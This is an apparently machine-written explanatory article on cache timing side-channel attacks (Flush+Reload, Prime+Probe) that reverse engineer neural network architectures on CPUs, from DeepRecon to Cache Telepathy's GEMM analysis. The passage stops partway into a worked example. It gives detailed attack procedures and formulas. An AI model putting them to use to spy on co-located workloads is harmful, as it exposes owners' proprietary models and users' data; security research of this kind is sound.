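# Cache-based timing attacks that reverse engineer neural networks on CPUs

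## How can a processor's cache give away a neural network?

In a cache-based timing attack, an attacker learns what another program, the victim, is doing by timing their own memory accesses. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small, fast store that holds recently used memory. Memory that any program has used recently therefore loads faster, and the attacker can use this difference to work out which code the victim has just run. Cryptographers first used the method to recover secret keys. From 2018 on, researchers applied it to neural networks and found that the sequence of code a network runs reveals much of its architecture: the number, types, sizes and connections of its layers.

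The cache is one example of a side channel, a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about it. The power a chip draws is another, but measuring it usually requires a probe and physical access to the device. A cache attacker needs neither physical access nor administrator rights, but must run a program on the same processor as the victim, which researchers call co-location.

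### The parts of a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. In a fully connected layer, every unit (or neuron) computes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the input and computes a weighted sum of the patch under each filter at each position. Pooling layers reduce the width and height of the result. An activation function applies a simple non-linear rule to each value; the usual one, relu, replaces negative numbers with zero. Some networks also have shortcuts, which add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's. ResNet, an image classifier often used as the target in these experiments, has shortcuts, but the older VGG does not.

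The weights are the multipliers in all those sums. A designer chooses the architecture, and training then finds the weights. Like many papers in the field, *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) calls the architecture "hyper-parameters" and the weights "parameters", which are easy to confuse. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey, credits *Cache Telepathy* with recovering parameters, but that paper claims only to narrow the architecture to a shortlist of candidates.

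### Why an owner hides the architecture

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) points out that no single architecture does well on every task. Companies and researchers therefore spend a good deal of effort finding one that suits theirs. A competitor who copies the design skips that search, though it is harder to say how much this saves. A thief who has only the architecture still has to pay to train the weights. Mohammadi and colleagues, arguing that models are valuable property, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the owner started from a published design, the attacker learns only which one.

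The architecture probably matters more as a first step towards other attacks. In model extraction, the attacker sends made-up inputs to the victim's service and trains a substitute network on the answers so that it behaves like the victim's. Without the architecture, they have to guess one, train it, check how well it agrees with the victim's network, and start again if it falls short. Each round can take hours or days. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier brute-force search that used 40 days of GPU time on 10,000 candidate architectures for LeNet, a small network from the 1990s.

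Membership inference aims to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data. The attacker trains several networks with the victim's architecture, studies how their outputs differ between records they were and were not trained on, and looks for the same pattern in the victim's outputs. Yan and colleagues argue that guessing the wrong architecture both wastes computing time and adds misleading results to the comparison.

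Hong and colleagues also describe a hypothetical evasion attack on an anti-virus product that uses a neural network to recognise malware. The attacker persuades a user of the product to install a browser extension, which monitors the cache while the product scans files. Using the inferred architecture, the attacker trains a similar network on public samples, then tests malware against it until some of it evades detection, without exposing the failed attempts to the real product. The scenario shows why someone might want an architecture even if it has no commercial value.

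Extraction and membership attacks often seem to be possible without knowing the victim's architecture, though knowing it makes them easier. Yan and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that the ones they discuss all require it. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) inferred only a network's depth, ran an automated search over designs of that depth, and got a substitute whose test accuracy was within 5% of the victim's. Their victims were VGG-like networks that classified small images, so the result may not apply to other kinds of networks.

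### Lines, sets and levels

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used memory in its caches. It moves data in and out of them in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, typically 64 bytes each. The Intel Core i5-3470, the main test processor in Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014), has a typical layout. Each of its four cores has two private level-1 caches, 32 KB for instructions and 32 KB for data, and a private 256 KB level-2 cache. All four cores share a 6 MB level-3 cache, called the last-level cache.

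When a program asks for memory, the processor checks the level-1, level-2 and last-level caches in order, then goes to main memory if none of them has the data. Finding the data in a cache is called a hit, and failing to find it is a miss. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues, 2015) gives about 4 clock cycles for a level-1 access, about 40 for a last-level access, and more than 150 for a last-level miss. A cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond at 3 GHz, but a program can measure these differences with the processor's cycle counter.

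A line's address determines which group of places in the cache, called a cache set, can hold it. The last-level cache of the i5-3470 has 8,192 sets, each with room for 12 lines. When a thirteenth line needs a place in a set, the processor evicts one of the twelve. On the Intel chips in these papers, the last-level cache also holds a copy of everything in the cores' private caches, and evicting a line from the last level removes it from the private caches as well. An attacker on one core can therefore push the victim's line out of another core's private cache, and the victim's next use of that line then has to go through the level that both cores share.

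The processor and the operating system stop one program from reading another's memory, but a program can still detect that the cache has changed. An attacker can use this to learn that the victim used a certain line of code or data, and roughly when, but not the numbers in it. For a neural network, this reveals information about the architecture. Different types of layer call different functions in the software library. The matrix-multiplication routine works through its matrices block by block, so it runs for more rounds when a layer is larger. Changing the weights mostly leaves this sequence of calls the same.

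### Flush+Reload

Flush+Reload works on memory that the attacker and victim share. Such sharing is common. When two programs use the same library, the operating system normally keeps one copy of the library's code in memory and lets both read it. Some systems also use page deduplication, which scans memory for identical pages and merges them, even between separate virtual machines. If either program tries to write to a shared page, the system first makes a private copy, so neither can tamper with the other's code. As long as both only read, they use the same physical memory and therefore the same cache entries.

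The attacker picks a line inside a function of interest. One round then goes as follows:

1. Flush. The attacker evicts the line from every cache on the chip, using an instruction that the processor provides for this purpose.
2. Wait. The victim runs for a short, fixed interval.
3. Reload. The attacker loads the line and times the load. A fast load means that the victim fetched the line during the interval, so it was running that function. A slow load means that the line had to come from main memory, so the victim had left it alone.

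On the i5-3470, Yarom and Falkner found that nearly all loads from the level-1 cache took 44 cycles, including measurement overhead, while over 98% of loads from memory took between 270 and 290. They set the threshold at 120 cycles, and the gap is wide enough that a single reading is usually enough to tell the two apart. They recovered an average of 96.7% of the bits of a secret encryption key by observing one signature or decryption from a separate virtual machine on an otherwise idle computer.

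The attack is precise because it monitors a single 64-byte cache line, but the attacker misses any access by the victim that overlaps with the reload. Waiting longer makes this rarer but the timing coarser. Yarom and Falkner reduce missed accesses by choosing lines inside loops, which the victim uses repeatedly. False hits also occur because processors sometimes fetch a line in advance that the program never uses.

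### Prime+Probe

Without shared pages Flush+Reload has nothing to flush, and according to Yan and colleagues most cloud providers turn page deduplication off for security reasons. Prime+Probe gets by without it. The attacker collects addresses in their own memory that belong to the same cache set as the victim's line, and uses them like this:

1. Prime. The attacker loads all of these addresses, which fills the set and evicts the victim's line.
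2. Wait. The victim runs.
3. Probe. The attacker loads the same addresses again and times them. Here a slow result is the sign of activity: some other program has brought a line into the set and displaced one of the attacker's. A fast result means that the set is as the attacker left it.

The probe refills the set, so it also serves as the prime for the next round. Finding the addresses that fill the set is the laborious part, because a line's position in the last-level cache depends on its physical address, which is hidden from ordinary programs. Liu and colleagues solved this by testing which of the attacker's own lines displaced one another.

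Prime+Probe is noisier partly because it monitors a whole cache set, where a line from any program looks the same as the victim's. Eviction is also less reliable than described above, because newer processors do not always evict the oldest line. Gruss and Czerny (2025), in *Side-Channel Security*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, report that loading one set's worth of addresses works only 75% of the time on Intel's Haswell chips. A better order of accesses raises the success rate above 99.97%.

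In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues ran Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe against the same matrix-multiplication routine, which allows a direct comparison. Their machine had a four-core Intel Xeon E3 with 8 MB of last-level cache, and the attacker and victim ran on different cores. The attacker checked two addresses inside the routine every 2,000 cycles, which is less than a microsecond. For Flush+Reload, they counted reloads under 75 cycles as hits, and for Prime+Probe, they counted probes over 500 cycles as misses. The probe threshold is much higher because a probe times the loading of every line in a set, while a reload times only one line.

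In both traces (the time-ordered records of these readings), the victim's calls appeared as clusters because the addresses lay inside loops. The noise in the Flush+Reload trace was scattered single readings, which are easy to discard. In the Prime+Probe trace, false misses came in short runs, which are harder to tell from the victim's calls. These runs occur because the victim's line can stay in the set through several primes, and every probe is slow until the line is evicted. Yan and colleagues removed most of this noise by discarding clusters that were too short or oddly spaced, which was possible because matrix multiplication is so regular. The noise would be harder to remove if the victim's calls were less predictable.

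Hong and colleagues chose Flush+Reload for its lower noise. The trade-off has changed little since. *PhotoFinish* (2026) still describes Flush+Reload as the precise method and Prime+Probe as the one that needs no shared memory.

### Attacks with similar names

A different attack times a whole inference, which is one complete run of a trained network on an input. Duddu and colleagues sent ordinary queries to a network and measured how long it took to answer. Deeper networks take longer, so a statistical model fitted to networks of known depth could estimate the number of layers from the total time. The attacker doesn't need to run a program on the victim's machine, but does need the same type of processor for calibration. Each query gives only one measurement, while a cache attack gives thousands within a single inference. For this reason, Mohammadi and colleagues list cache leakage and timing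 leakage as separate sources.

"Cache" can also mean the prompt cache, or key-value cache, on a server for large language models. The serving software uses this data structure to save the intermediate results, or "keys and values", of text it has already processed, and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same words. It is unrelated to the processor's cache lines and sets, but it also leaks information through timing, because the first word of the answer arrives sooner if the server has recently processed the same opening. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who submits guesses at a customer's name and infers from the delay whether another user's prompt contained it. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "software-level timing side channel" and assumes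 an attacker who can send queries but cannot run code on the server. Such an attacker learns about other people's prompts, not about the network's architecture.

However, papers that mention language models in their titles can be about different kinds of cache. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) is about the processor's own cache, and it describes an attack that reconstructs the text a model produces on a personal computer.

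## What can be learned from which library functions run?

Developers usually build neural networks with a framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which calls one of its own functions for each layer. Both frameworks are open source, so an attacker can work out beforehand which function handles which kind of layer and where its code sits in the shared library. During the attack, the attacker uses Flush+Reload to record which of those functions run and in what order.

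Hong and colleagues tracked which library functions ran in their 2018 attack, DeepRecon. In *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) also measured how long each operation took to estimate layer sizes. Both attacks recovered real networks accurately, but the attacker needed to know a good deal about how such networks are built.

### The functions that DeepRecon monitors

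Hong and colleagues went through the code of TensorFlow 1.9 and chose ten functions. Eight of them correspond to attributes of the architecture:

- convolutional layers
- fully connected layers
- relus
- softmaxes, which turn the network's final scores into probabilities
- max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch
- average-pooling layers, which take the mean of each patch
- merges, which add the outputs of two layers where a shortcut ends
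- biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums

TensorFlow calls the matching function once for each instance of an attribute, so if the relu function runs 18 times during one inference, the network has 18 relus.

The other two functions help the attacker interpret the record. One runs once per query, so its calls mark where each inference stops and the next starts. The other runs only during training, and the number of calls to it shows how many layers the victim is updating.

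All ten functions sit between the TensorFlow interfaces that programmers use and the code written for particular hardware. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which interface the victim used, and Hong and colleagues expect the attack to work even if a GPU does the arithmetic.

The DeepRecon experiments used an Intel i7-4600M, a laptop processor with 4 MB of last-level cache. The attacker and the victim were ordinary programs under the same operating system, Ubuntu 16.04, and shared one copy of TensorFlow. The attack targeted 13 well-known image-recognition networks, including two versions of VGG and three of ResNet.

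### How accurate the counts are

For each network, Hong and colleagues observed ten separate queries, averaged the counts for each attribute, and added up the differences from the true values. In their table, this gives 1.1 errors out of 62 attributes for VGG19 and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet50 (whose true counts add up to 172). Their text gives higher figures, 2.6 and 3.1. The table may understate the errors in a single query, because averaging lets an overcount in one query cancel an undercount in another.

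They put the errors down to chance: some calls overlap with a reload, and other programs sometimes evict the monitored line before the attacker reloads it. Across ten runs, they found no pattern in which attributes were wrong or where. That explanation seems right for VGG19 and ResNet50, but some of the other networks have errors that are too large and too regular to be chance. The following counts are averages from the same single-query observations:

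| Network | Convolutions: true / observed | Relus: true / observed | Merges: true / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 16 / 16.2 | 18 / 18.0 | 0 / 0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 53 / 54.7 | 49 / 48.9 | 16 / 15.9 |
| ResNet101 | 101 / 106.9 | 97 / 96.9 | 32 / 98.7 |
| ResNet152 | 155 / 164.3 | 150 / 150.7 | 50 / 151.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 120 / 125.4 | 121 / 119.7 | 58 / 59.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 94 / 86.9 | 76 / 62.9 | 15 / 14.7 |

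For ResNet101, the attacker counted an average of 98.7 merges, three times as many as the network has. Hong and colleagues got the same average from ten queries in a row as from ten separate ones, so noise can't be the reason. TensorFlow probably uses the monitored function for other operations too. For InceptionV3, the attacker counted too few convolutions and relus. That network's layers run in parallel branches, and calls that happen close together may register as one.

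### Rebuilding the sequence of layers

The order of the calls shows how the layers fit together. VGG16 is the easier example because its convolutions come in groups that each end with a pooling layer. The attacker splits the recorded sequence at the pooling calls and gets five groups of two, two, three, three and three convolutions, followed by three fully connected layers. Hong and colleagues captured this sequence without errors and compared it with the published VGG designs. Configurations C and D both matched because they have the same layers in the same order. They differ in the size of some filters, which doesn't affect the sequence of calls.

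ResNet50 starts with a convolution and a max-pooling layer, continues with 16 blocks, and ends with a fully connected layer. Each block ends in a merge. There are two kinds: a residual block has four convolutions, and an identity block has three. The attacker rebuilds the network as follows:

1. Split the sequence into blocks. Hong and colleagues describe doing this at the pooling layers, but ResNet50 has only one max-pooling layer, and in the sequence they print, the merges separate the blocks.
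2. Count the convolutions in each block, and label it as a residual block or an identity block.
3. Count the fully connected layers at the end, and compare the result with known designs.

This gives four residual blocks and twelve identity blocks. Together they contain 52 convolutions, and the first convolution in the network brings the total to 53, which is correct.

The recorded sequence contained mistakes. In the residual blocks, the relus appeared after the wrong convolutions, and at least one identity block was missing a convolution. The attacker could still label these blocks because they knew that ResNet has only two kinds of residual block. Without that knowledge, they would have had no reason to suspect that a block recorded with two convolutions was missing one.

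Hong and colleagues wrote in 2018 that DeepRecon could reconstruct arbitrary architectures. In 2020, they acknowledged that the attacker must already know which family the network belongs to, so DeepRecon cannot steal a new design. The later description fits the ResNet50 experiment better.

### Recognising a known network

Regular miscounts matter much less if the attacker only wants to recognise a network it has seen before. If ResNet101 always appears to have about 99 merges, that number identifies it as well as the true one would. Hong and colleagues tested this by recording each of the 13 networks 50 times, which gave 650 observations. They then trained decision trees, which classify by applying a series of simple checks to the counts, to identify the network. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the observations and testing on the rest, and repeated this until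 every fifth had served as the test set.

The trees' average accuracy was 90%, which is a better guide to what an attacker should expect than the best tree's perfect score. Hong and colleagues conclude from that best score that the trees can be "perfect predictors". Average accuracy rose to 99% when the trees only had to name the family, and to at least 98% when they had to tell apart the versions within one family. The counts of ReLUs, merges and convolutions were the most informative for telling all 13 networks apart, so the researchers' proposed defences disguise these in particular.

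A tree can only output one of the 13 network names it was trained on. If the victim ran some other network, the tree would output the name of whichever of the 13 had similar counts.

Recognising a published network is most useful when the victim has used transfer learning. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network that someone else has trained, called the teacher, keeps most of its layers unchanged, and trains only the last few on their own data. The teacher's weights are often public, so an attacker who recognises the teacher can download them. If the attacker also observes the training, they can count how many layers the developer updated. Hong and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker with some of the victim's training data could then train those last layers themselves and approximate the whole network.

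For a network that isn't already public, DeepRecon leaves much of the architecture unknown. It gives the types and order of the layers, but not the number or size of the filters in a convolution or the number of units in a fully connected layer. Two networks with the same types of layers in the same order produce the same sequence of calls, even if their widths are very different.

### Adding the duration of each operation

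The 2020 attack tries to fill these gaps. It targets new designs, including those produced by neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program generates and tests candidate architectures. Such a network may not belong to any published family, which would leave the attacker with nothing to compare it with.

Hong and colleagues monitored functions in PyTorch 1.2 and TensorFlow 1.14 on an Intel E3-1245v6 with 8 MB of last-level cache, with the victim running in a virtual machine. They assume that the attacker has a virtual machine or container on the same computer and uses the same version of the framework as the victim. Because the attack is again Flush+Reload, the attacker and victim must also share the framework's memory pages. The attacker needs to record only one inference and can do the rest of the work elsewhere.

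They explain the method with a small example called ToyNet, which takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and performs six operations. The first is a convolution with ten filters, each of which produces one grid of values, called a channel. The second is batch normalisation, which rescales the values. The third is a depthwise convolution, in which each filter works on a single channel instead of combining all of them. Another batch normalisation follows, and then a relu6, a relu that also caps values at six. Finally, a shortcut adds the output of the first batch normalisation to the result.

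The raw trace is a long list of cache hits, each with a time in clock cycles and the name of a function. One convolution can cause many hits, because its code stays in use while it runs. The trace also contains hits from the matrix-multiplication routine that does the arithmetic inside the convolutions. To clean it, the attacker combines hits that are close together into a single call, and counts the matrix multiplications within each layer. For ToyNet in PyTorch, the cleaned trace has one entry per operation, and the time from one entry to the next gives the duration:

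| Operation | Start, in cycles after the first call | Duration in cycles | Matrix multiplications counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| Batch normalisation | 2,000,000 | 1,370,000 | 0 |
| Convolution (depthwise) | 3,370,000 | 3,668,000 | 10 |
| Batch normalisation | 7,038,000 | 612,000 | 0 |
| Relu6 | 7,650,000 | 390,000 | 0 |
| Addition | 8,040,000 | not measured | 0 |

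PyTorch calls the same function for ordinary and depthwise convolutions, but an attacker can tell them apart by counting matrix multiplications. PyTorch performs one for each channel of a depthwise convolution, so a count of ten means that the layer has ten channels. The convolution before it must then have ten filters.

The attacker still has to work out how the operations connect. The last entry in the trace is an addition, which has two inputs, so the attacker can tell that a shortcut ends there, but the trace doesn't show where it begins. Hong and colleagues count ten possible graphs, or diagrams of which operation feeds which, for ToyNet. Each graph could also have many combinations of filter sizes and channel counts.

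To narrow these down, the attacker first builds a lookup table on similar hardware by running layers with many different settings and recording how long each takes and how many matrix multiplications it performs. They then go through each candidate graph from the input onwards, choose settings that match the trace, and discard the graph if the sizes stop fitting together. The ToyNet example does not end with a single answer, because the matrix-multiplication counts left two possible filter sizes for the first convolution, 3 and 5.

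Hong and colleagues justify using durations by saying that the time a layer takes is proportional to the number of multiplications in it. ToyNet contradicts this. Its first convolution takes 27 multiplications per output value if the filters are 3 pixels wide, as in the paper's text, or three if they are 1 pixel wide, as in the program listing. The depthwise convolution takes only one per output value and produces about the same number of values, yet it took almost twice as long, probably because ten small matrix multiplications involve more overhead than one larger one. The lookup table avoids this problem because it contains measured times, but the attacker has to measure them on hardware and software very similar to the victim's.

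### Reconstructing MalConv

The researchers then attacked two published systems. One was MalConv, a malware detector that reads the raw bytes of a program file. They targeted the hand-designed steps that prepare those bytes for the network. These steps include two parallel branches whose results MalConv multiplies together.

The algorithm that generates the candidate graphs works backwards from the last operation in the trace. It connects an operation with one input to the operation before it. An operation with two inputs, such as a multiplication, joins two branches, so the algorithm tries different ways of dividing the earlier operations between them and traces each branch back in the same way. For MalConv, this produced 20 candidates.

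For the lookup table, the researchers measured convolutions with eight channel counts, ten filter lengths and nine strides (the distance a filter moves at each step), as well as fully connected layers of various sizes. They then checked which candidate designs could turn MalConv's input of 8 by 2,000,000 values into a single output value. Only one could, and it matched the real design exactly. The attack could not have found a setting missing from the table, so the attacker needs a good idea of which values are plausible.

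### Reconstructing ProxylessNAS-CPU

The other victim was ProxylessNAS-CPU, a much deeper image-recognition network. *ProxylessNAS* (Cai, Zhu and Han, 2018) presented a search method that designs networks for particular hardware, and the method found this one for CPUs. The network has so many branches that trying every way of connecting the individual operations would be infeasible.

Hong and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows three things about the search space (the set of designs that the victim's search could have produced): which types of layer it allows, that groups of layers repeat as blocks, and that a block has at most nine operations. They take this information from *MnasNet* (2018), which describes a method of searching for networks that run quickly on phones.

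The attacker looks for repeated sequences of one to nine operations in the trace. They discard any that break the rules of the search space, such as a convolution without a batch normalisation after it, and keep the most frequent sequence of each length. One eight-operation sequence appeared 15 times. It consists of a convolution, a depthwise convolution and another convolution, each followed by batch normalisation, with a relu6 after each of the first two batch normalisations. A nine-operation version, which ends with an addition, appeared eight times. Treating such sequences as units reduced the possibilities to 180,224 graphs.

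The sizes then ruled out all but one. In one depthwise convolution, for example, the attacker counted 143 matrix multiplications. Designers usually choose even numbers of channels, so the real number was probably 142 or 144, and it was 144. An attacker who knew the victim's search method could have identified 144 immediately, because Cai and colleagues allowed blocks to widen their input by a factor of 3 or 6, and this block's 24 input channels could therefore only have become 72 or 144.

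Hong and colleagues report 0% error for both MalConv and ProxylessNAS-CPU, meaning every connection and size was correct. This result is much more complete than DeepRecon's. However, they report only one reconstruction of each system, so it is hard to tell how often the attack would fail.

They also say that the attack works without knowledge of the architecture family, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The attacker doesn't know that ProxylessNAS-CPU is based on MobileNetV2, a published network for phones. But the MnasNet search space consists of variations on MobileNetV2, so an attacker who knows that space already has much of the same information. The researchers say the space contains about 10<sup>13</sup> designs, compared with 10<sup>39</sup> if every layer could vary independently.

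The attacker also assumed a slightly wrong search space, with filters 1, 3 or 5 pixels wide, whereas Cai and colleagues allowed widths of 3, 5 or 7. The attack could not have correctly identified a layer with 7-pixel filters. Since the attack made no errors, ProxylessNAS-CPU presumably has no such layers, which would fit Cai and colleagues' observation that their search chose smaller operations for CPUs than for GPUs.

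Rules like these take expertise to write, and an attacker may need new ones for each search space. In *NASPY*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier attacks for depending on such manual analysis or handling only simple operations. They trained two sequence-to-sequence models, a type of network often used for translation, to convert side-channel recordings into lists of operations. This removes much of the manual work, but the models got some operations wrong, with error rates of 3.2% and 11.3%.

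### How much work the attack saves

Hong and colleagues say that they reconstructed ProxylessNAS-CPU in 12 CPU hours, whereas running an architecture search from scratch takes 40,000 GPU hours. The larger figure is not for the search that found ProxylessNAS-CPU, so comparing the two does not show how much computing time the attack saves.

Hong and colleagues give it as the approximate number of GPU hours needed to find NASNet, a different network. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports finding NASNet by running 500 GPUs for four days. That is 48,000 GPU hours, although the paper gives 2,000, which is the number of GPU days. Cai and colleagues also list 48,000 GPU hours for NASNet and 40,000 for MnasNet, so Hong and colleagues may have confused the two.

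Cai and colleagues estimated the MnasNet figure from the 8,000 networks that the search trained, each for five passes through the training data. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same numbers but assumes slower training, which gives about 91,000 GPU hours.

Cai and colleagues report that their search for the phone version of the network took 200 GPU hours. The CPU version came from the same method, so it probably took a similar amount of time. Hong and colleagues argue in a note that the 200 hours leave out the work of producing the network from which the search began, which they say was one such as NASNet. But Cai and colleagues began with MobileNetV2, which they list as designed by hand, and Hong and colleagues say the same later in their paper. Designing MobileNetV2 must have taken work too, but it was already public.

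A fairer comparison is therefore 12 CPU hours for the attack against about 200 GPU hours for the search. The attack is still cheaper, especially since an hour on a GPU usually costs more than an hour on a CPU, but the search takes only a two-hundredth of the GPU time that the researchers' comparison suggests.

Faster searches also give a thief less reason to steal the result. The ProxylessNAS method is public, so anyone with suitable data could run a 200 GPU hour search instead of breaking into the victim's computer. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar figure, 216 GPU hours, for FBNet, another search method from the same period. The attack may save more work when the design came from human trial and error, as MalConv's did, because a competitor can't simply rerun that process.

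## How does timing a matrix multiplication reveal the sizes of its matrices?

Hong and colleagues estimated the sizes of layers from how long each one took. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues instead examined the matrix multiplication that makes up most of the work in a convolutional or fully connected layer. The library routine that multiplies the matrices cuts them into pieces of a known size, so an attacker who counts the pieces can calculate how large the matrices are.

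### What the routine computes

The routine is GEMM, short for general matrix multiply. It computes

C = αAB + βC

where A, B and C are matrices and α and β are ordinary numbers. A has m rows and k columns, B has k rows and n columns, and C has m rows and n columns. The attacker wants m, k and n.

The work in a matrix multiplication grows with the product of m, k and n, so doubling m and halving n leaves the total time about the same. To separate the three dimensions, the attacker needs to observe what happens during the call, not just how long the whole call takes.

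### Why libraries cut matrices into blocks

A matrix multiplication uses the same numbers many times. Each number in A, for instance, takes part in n multiplications. If the matrices are too large for the cache, a simple program has to fetch the same numbers from main memory repeatedly, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for them.

Goto and van de Geijn, in *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication*, describe the usual solution, known as Goto's algorithm. The library takes a block of A small enough to stay in the cache and does a large amount of work with it before moving to the next one. They estimate that when the block has m<sub>c</sub> rows and k<sub>c</sub> columns and B has many columns, the processor performs about 2m<sub>c</sub>k<sub>c</sub> / (2m<sub>c</sub> + k<sub>c</sub>) arithmetic operations for every number it moves between memory and cache. For a block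 of 512 by 256, this is about 205.

Larger blocks are therefore better, as long as they fit in the cache. Goto and van de Geijn put the block of A in the level-2 cache, which holds much more than level 1 and can still supply numbers fast enough. Smith and van de Geijn (2019) write in *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* that this algorithm, which keeps a block of A in level 2 and a wider strip of B in level 3, has guided CPU libraries for almost two decades.

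Before multiplying, the library copies each block into a buffer, a step called packing. A block contains only part of each column of the full matrix, so its numbers are scattered across memory. The processor keeps a short list of the memory pages it has used recently and stalls when it needs a page that is not on the list. Packing reduces these stalls by putting the block into as few pages as possible. The library uses separate functions to copy A and B, which the attacker can monitor.

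Yan and colleagues' main target was OpenBLAS, an open-source library that implements Goto's algorithm. On their machine, its routine for double-precision numbers used these sizes:

- P = 512, the number of rows in a block of A
- Q = 256, the number of columns in a block of A, and of rows in a block of B
- R = 16,384, the number of columns in a block of B

Yan and colleagues say that these sizes let the block of A fit in the level-2 cache. On their test machine it doesn't fit, because 512 × 256 numbers of 8 bytes each take up 1 MB and the level-2 cache holds 256 KB. According to OpenBLAS's *FAQ*, the developers find the sizes by experiment, and half the level-2 cache is only a rule of thumb for where to start. The mismatch doesn't affect the attack, because the attacker needs to know the sizes but not why they were chosen. OpenBLAS publishes them in its source code. They vary with the processor,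 but the attacker is running on the same processor as the victim and can usually identify the model.

### The order of the calls

OpenBLAS works through the blocks in three nested loops. Loop 1, the outermost, takes the columns of B in groups of up to R. Within each group, Loop 2 goes through the k dimension in steps of up to Q. Loop 3 then goes through the rows of A in steps of up to P. The number of iterations in each loop is the dimension divided by the block size, rounded up:

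- iter<sub>1</sub> = n / R
- iter<sub>2</sub> = k / Q
- iter<sub>3</sub> = m / P

Three functions do the work inside these loops. One called itcopy packs a block of A, oncopy packs columns of B, and the kernel multiplies what they have packed. Each iteration of Loop 2 calls them in the same order:

1. The library calls itcopy once to pack the first block of A.
2. It calls oncopy to pack 24 columns of B, then calls the kernel to multiply the block of A by those columns. It repeats this pair of calls until it has used all the columns in the group. The number of pairs is iter<sub>4</sub>, which is the number of columns divided by 24, rounded up.
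3. It calls itcopy to pack the next block of A, then calls the kernel to multiply it by all the columns of B, which are still in their buffer. It repeats this pair for each remaining block of A, which makes iter<sub>3</sub> − 1 pairs.

The whole pattern then starts again for the next iteration of Loop 2. One multiplication produces iter<sub>1</sub> × iter<sub>2</sub> patterns.

An attacker can't count the iterations directly by monitoring the instructions at the start of each loop, according to the 2018 preprint by Yan and colleagues. The instructions that start Loop 1 and Loop 2 lie in the same 64-byte cache line, and those that start Loop 3 are in a line very close by, so the attacker can't tell the loops apart. The copying functions and the kernel are much further from one another in memory.

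The first instruction of each function is also a poor one to monitor, because a processor that wrongly guesses which way a program will branch can fetch the start of a function that the victim never calls. Yan and colleagues instead monitored instructions in the loops that make up the body of each function. The victim runs each of these instructions many times per call, so a real call leaves a cluster of readings in the trace.

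Cache Telepathy found that monitoring itcopy and oncopy was enough, without monitoring the kernel. Its published trace shows one iteration of Loop 2, in which the victim calls itcopy once, oncopy 11 times over about 5,000 readings, and then itcopy twice more. From these counts the attacker gets iter<sub>4</sub> = 11 and iter<sub>3</sub> = 3. The calls to oncopy are about 450 readings apart, so they are easy to tell apart.

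### Turning calls into sizes

Counting the blocks of A gives m only to the nearest 512 rows. Yan and colleagues get a closer figure from how OpenBLAS handles a dimension that doesn't divide evenly into blocks. To avoid a very small final block, the library adds the leftover part to the last full block and splits the total into two equal halves. The last two iterations of Loop 3 then each handle (P + m mod P) / 2 rows, where m mod P is the remainder when m is divided by P. Yan and colleagues describe the same treatment for k and n.

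A smaller block takes less time, roughly in proportion to its size. The attacker can therefore compare the duration of a last iteration with that of a full-sized one and work out how large the last blocks were. The procedure has four steps:

1. Count the patterns in the whole multiplication. This gives iter<sub>1</sub> × iter<sub>2</sub>.
2. Find m. Within one pattern, count the itcopy–kernel pairs that follow the oncopy calls, and add 1 to get iter<sub>3</sub>. Then time a full-sized iteration of Loop 3 (t<sub>normal</sub>) and the last one (t<sub>small</sub>). The full-sized iteration can't be the first, which takes longer because it also packs B.

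   m = (iter<sub>3</sub> − 2) × P + 2 × (t<sub>small</sub> / t<sub>normal</sub>) × P

3. Find k. The last two iterations of Loop 1 handle fewer columns, so their patterns contain fewer oncopy calls. Count the patterns with the lower number and divide by two to get iter<sub>2</sub>. Then compare the duration of a full-sized Loop 2 iteration with that of the last one, this time measuring whole patterns.

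   k = (iter<sub>2</sub> − 2) × Q + 2 × (t′<sub>small</sub> / t′<sub>normal</sub>) × Q

4. Find n. Divide the total from step 1 by iter<sub>2</sub> to get iter<sub>1</sub>. The number of oncopy calls in the last patterns shows how many columns the last two groups contained, so this step needs no timing.

   n = (iter<sub>1</sub> − 2) × R + 2 × iter<sub>4</sub> × 24

The rules for iter<sub>2</sub> and n assume that Loop 1 runs at least twice, which requires more than 16,384 columns. In the layers that Yan and colleagues attacked, n was at most about 2,000, so Loop 1 ran once. Every pattern then belongs to the same Loop 1 iteration, so iter<sub>2</sub> is the number of patterns, and n is about iter<sub>4</sub> × 24. The attacker can recognise this case from the number of oncopy calls, because if there were two groups of columns, each would contain more than 8,192 columns and need at least 342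 calls.

### A worked example

Suppose the victim multiplies matrices with m = 1,700, k = 1,152 and n = 256. These dimensions are invented, but the block sizes are the test machine's.

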